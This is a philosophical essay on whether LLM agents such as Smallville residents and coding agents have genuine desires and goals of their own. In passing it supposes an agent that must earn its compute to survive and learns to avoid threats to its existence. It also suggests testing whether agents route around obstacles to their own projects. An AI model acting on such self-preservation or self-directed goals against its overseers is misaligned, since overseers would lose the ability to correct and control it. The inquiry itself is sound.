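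Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument depends on what the rest of the system does with a goal written in a file, since the sentence by itself is not a desire. In Smallville, the program retrieves relevant sentences and the model uses them to plan, so deleting a resident's goal from the file would probably change what the resident does.

The theories may also be too broad. Fictional characters behave as if they had desires, yet nobody thinks they do. According to Sorbonne Université, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini address this with a "Reality Requirement", under which a thing has no mental states if all its behaviour results from someone else's beliefs and desires about that behaviour. This excludes puppets, because the puppeteer chooses their movements. Smallville's residents meet the requirement because no designer had beliefs about each thing they would do.

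But the program prompts the language model to decide what a given resident should do next, much as a novelist decides what a character does. If the model itself has beliefs about how the resident should behave, the resident looks more like a character in a novel. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the model is part of the resident, not a separate author, but this is less convincing when the same model controls every resident in the town.

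Butlin accepts that Smallville's residents are agents and that they represent their goals, but denies that these goals are desires. He uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees that is off. The man sees nothing good about having radios on, and the urge has no connection with anything else he cares about. The urge combines with his beliefs to cause action, as a desire does, but doesn't seem to give him a reason to turn on a radio.

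Butlin concludes that a desire needs a richer role. It must play a part in practical reasoning, where an action can succeed or fail as a means to an end. The system must also acquire and revise its desires in a way that tends to make them fit together, as people do when they give up an ambition that conflicts with family life. Smallville's residents reflect on their memories, but their designers fixed their goals.

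Butlin's second condition does not seem to have been chosen just to exclude machines, since Shea independently regards mechanisms that keep representations coherent as characteristic of agents. A newborn baby wants milk without having revised anything, but its hunger is tied to a system of rewards that will go on shaping its other desires, a connection that a sentence in a Smallville file lacks.

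OpenClaw comes a little closer to Butlin's second condition, because the agent can rewrite the files that describe its personality and instructions. But these edits won't necessarily make the agent's goals more coherent.

*Desire homuncularism* also doubts that such systems care about their goals. AlphaGo has a complex model of Go, but its goal of winning may be as "thin" as a thermostat's target, and the same may be true of language models. The philosopher Keith Frankish describes this condition as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that a system can know a great deal without wanting anything.

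Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), are more cautious about language models than Goldstein was about Smallville. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world internally. One example is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. The evidence about goals is weaker. They think a model's behaviour in games suggests real planning, but they are not sure that its outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation.

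The two conclusions are compatible because Smallville's residents, unlike a chatbot, had a harness that kept their goals in a file and returned to them day after day. Part of the stability therefore came from ordinary software.

### Goals that come from staying alive

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reject the idea that a goal in a file could ever be enough. They use an account of agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde published in 2009, which has three conditions:

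1. *Individuality.* The system produces or maintains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings.
2. *Normativity.* Things are good or bad for the system because they help or threaten its continued existence.
3. *Interactional asymmetry.* The system itself is the source of what it does, and regulates its exchanges with its surroundings according to its own norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the parts it is made of, including the membrane around it. Sugar keeps this process going and poison stops it, so sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad, without anyone having to decide this. The bacterium also moves itself towards the sugar. A hospital patient whose nurse does everything for him also benefits, but the nurse is the one acting.

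Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and largely fails the third. It does not build or maintain itself, and its existence does not depend on answering well. Engineers set its training objective. It does nothing until a prompt arrives, and they compare what it then does to rolling downhill towards an answer. They allow that memory, planning and tools let a model partly "escape" this by reshaping the slope as it goes, but they still deny that the result is a genuine agent.

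Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence applies better to chatbots than to current agents. They write that a language model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to. But a coding agent can run a test, read the error and repair the code without a new message from its user. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that the test still supplies the standard for what counts as a mistake, and that nothing is at stake for the agent if the code fails.

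The main premise is that real goals must come from a system's own need to keep itself going. This explains the bacterium's goals well, but people also pursue goals that do nothing for their survival, and sometimes die for them. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore extend the account to habits and identity. A philosopher struggles to write a good paper because being a philosopher is part of her identity, and writing papers maintains that identity.

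If identity can replace metabolism as a requirement for having goals, it is harder to say why a machine could never have them. If an agent had to earn enough to pay for its own computing, and stopped for good when its account was empty, some outcomes would threaten its existence and it could learn to avoid them. Barandiaran and Almendros could object that someone else imposed the rule about the account and that the agent still does not build its own parts. But a bacterium did not choose its chemistry either, so the objection has to rest on self-production. Current LLM agents clearly do not produce themselves, but proponents of the other accounts dispute that having goals requires this.

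Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that the answer depends heavily on this choice of theory. They find it hard to deny that language models are agents if the mind consists of processing representations of the world, as many philosophers and AI researchers have held.

### Can a given goal become one's own?

People also work towards goals that others have set. An accountant who prepares a tax return because her employer asked her to is still an agent. She already had goals of her own, such as earning a salary, and she took on the employer's goal alongside them. She can refuse to falsify a figure, ask for a later deadline because her child is ill, or resign.

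A goal that someone gives her can also become hers in a stronger sense. Suppose she comes to care about well-kept accounts, goes on improving them after her employer has stopped asking, and would give up other things to do so. The goal is then her own, even though her employer supplied it. Most human goals come partly from parents, teachers or evolution, so an outside origin can't be what stops an LLM agent's goal from being its own.

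What a system can do with a goal matters more. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) observe that people mostly set the end goals of current AI systems, which are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) likewise describe the functions of such systems as "mostly externally imposed". Chai and Railton do not think agency has to work this way, since people and other animals also revise their end goals. Fixed responses take less thought but make an agent less able to cope when circumstances change.

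Like the accountant, an LLM agent can refuse a request, and it brings tendencies from training that no user asked for. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents (2025)* uses "preference rigidity" for how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks, and "goal persistence" for how it continues towards a goal despite obstacles. A model that refuses to help with a fraud, no matter who asks or how they phrase it, would rate highly on preference rigidity.

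An LLM agent normally drops a user's goal when the prompt changes. It may write a speech for one candidate in the morning and for her opponent in the afternoon. A professional speechwriter might do the same, but he would have continuing reasons of his own, such as his income or reputation. The closest equivalent in the model is a trained tendency to do what the current user asks, within limits. On Dennett's account, that tendency could count as a lasting goal because it predicts that the model will write both speeches. It would be an unusual goal for an agent to have as its own, because other people supply nearly all of its content.

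The accountant can also reconsider what she cares about, and her experience at work changes her. An LLM agent can save a new priority in a memory file, but changing the tendencies behind that choice requires further training, which its developer controls. This difference is a better reason than the origin of its goals to say that an LLM agent has less of an agenda of its own than a person.

One way to look for an agent's own goals is to run it without assigning a task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone? (2025)* reports 18 such runs. The agents' behavior was not random, and its patterns differed by model. None tried to continue beyond the end of its session or produced text expressing unhappiness about its interrupted existence.

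These patterns are weak evidence of goals. The harness kept calling the model, so the model had to produce something, and its characteristic way of filling the time may be just a habit. A better test would be to obstruct a project the agent had taken up and see whether it found a way around the obstacle. If it did, and returned to the project in later sessions without being told to, the project would be the agent's own goal in much the same sense that keeping good books is the accountant's.
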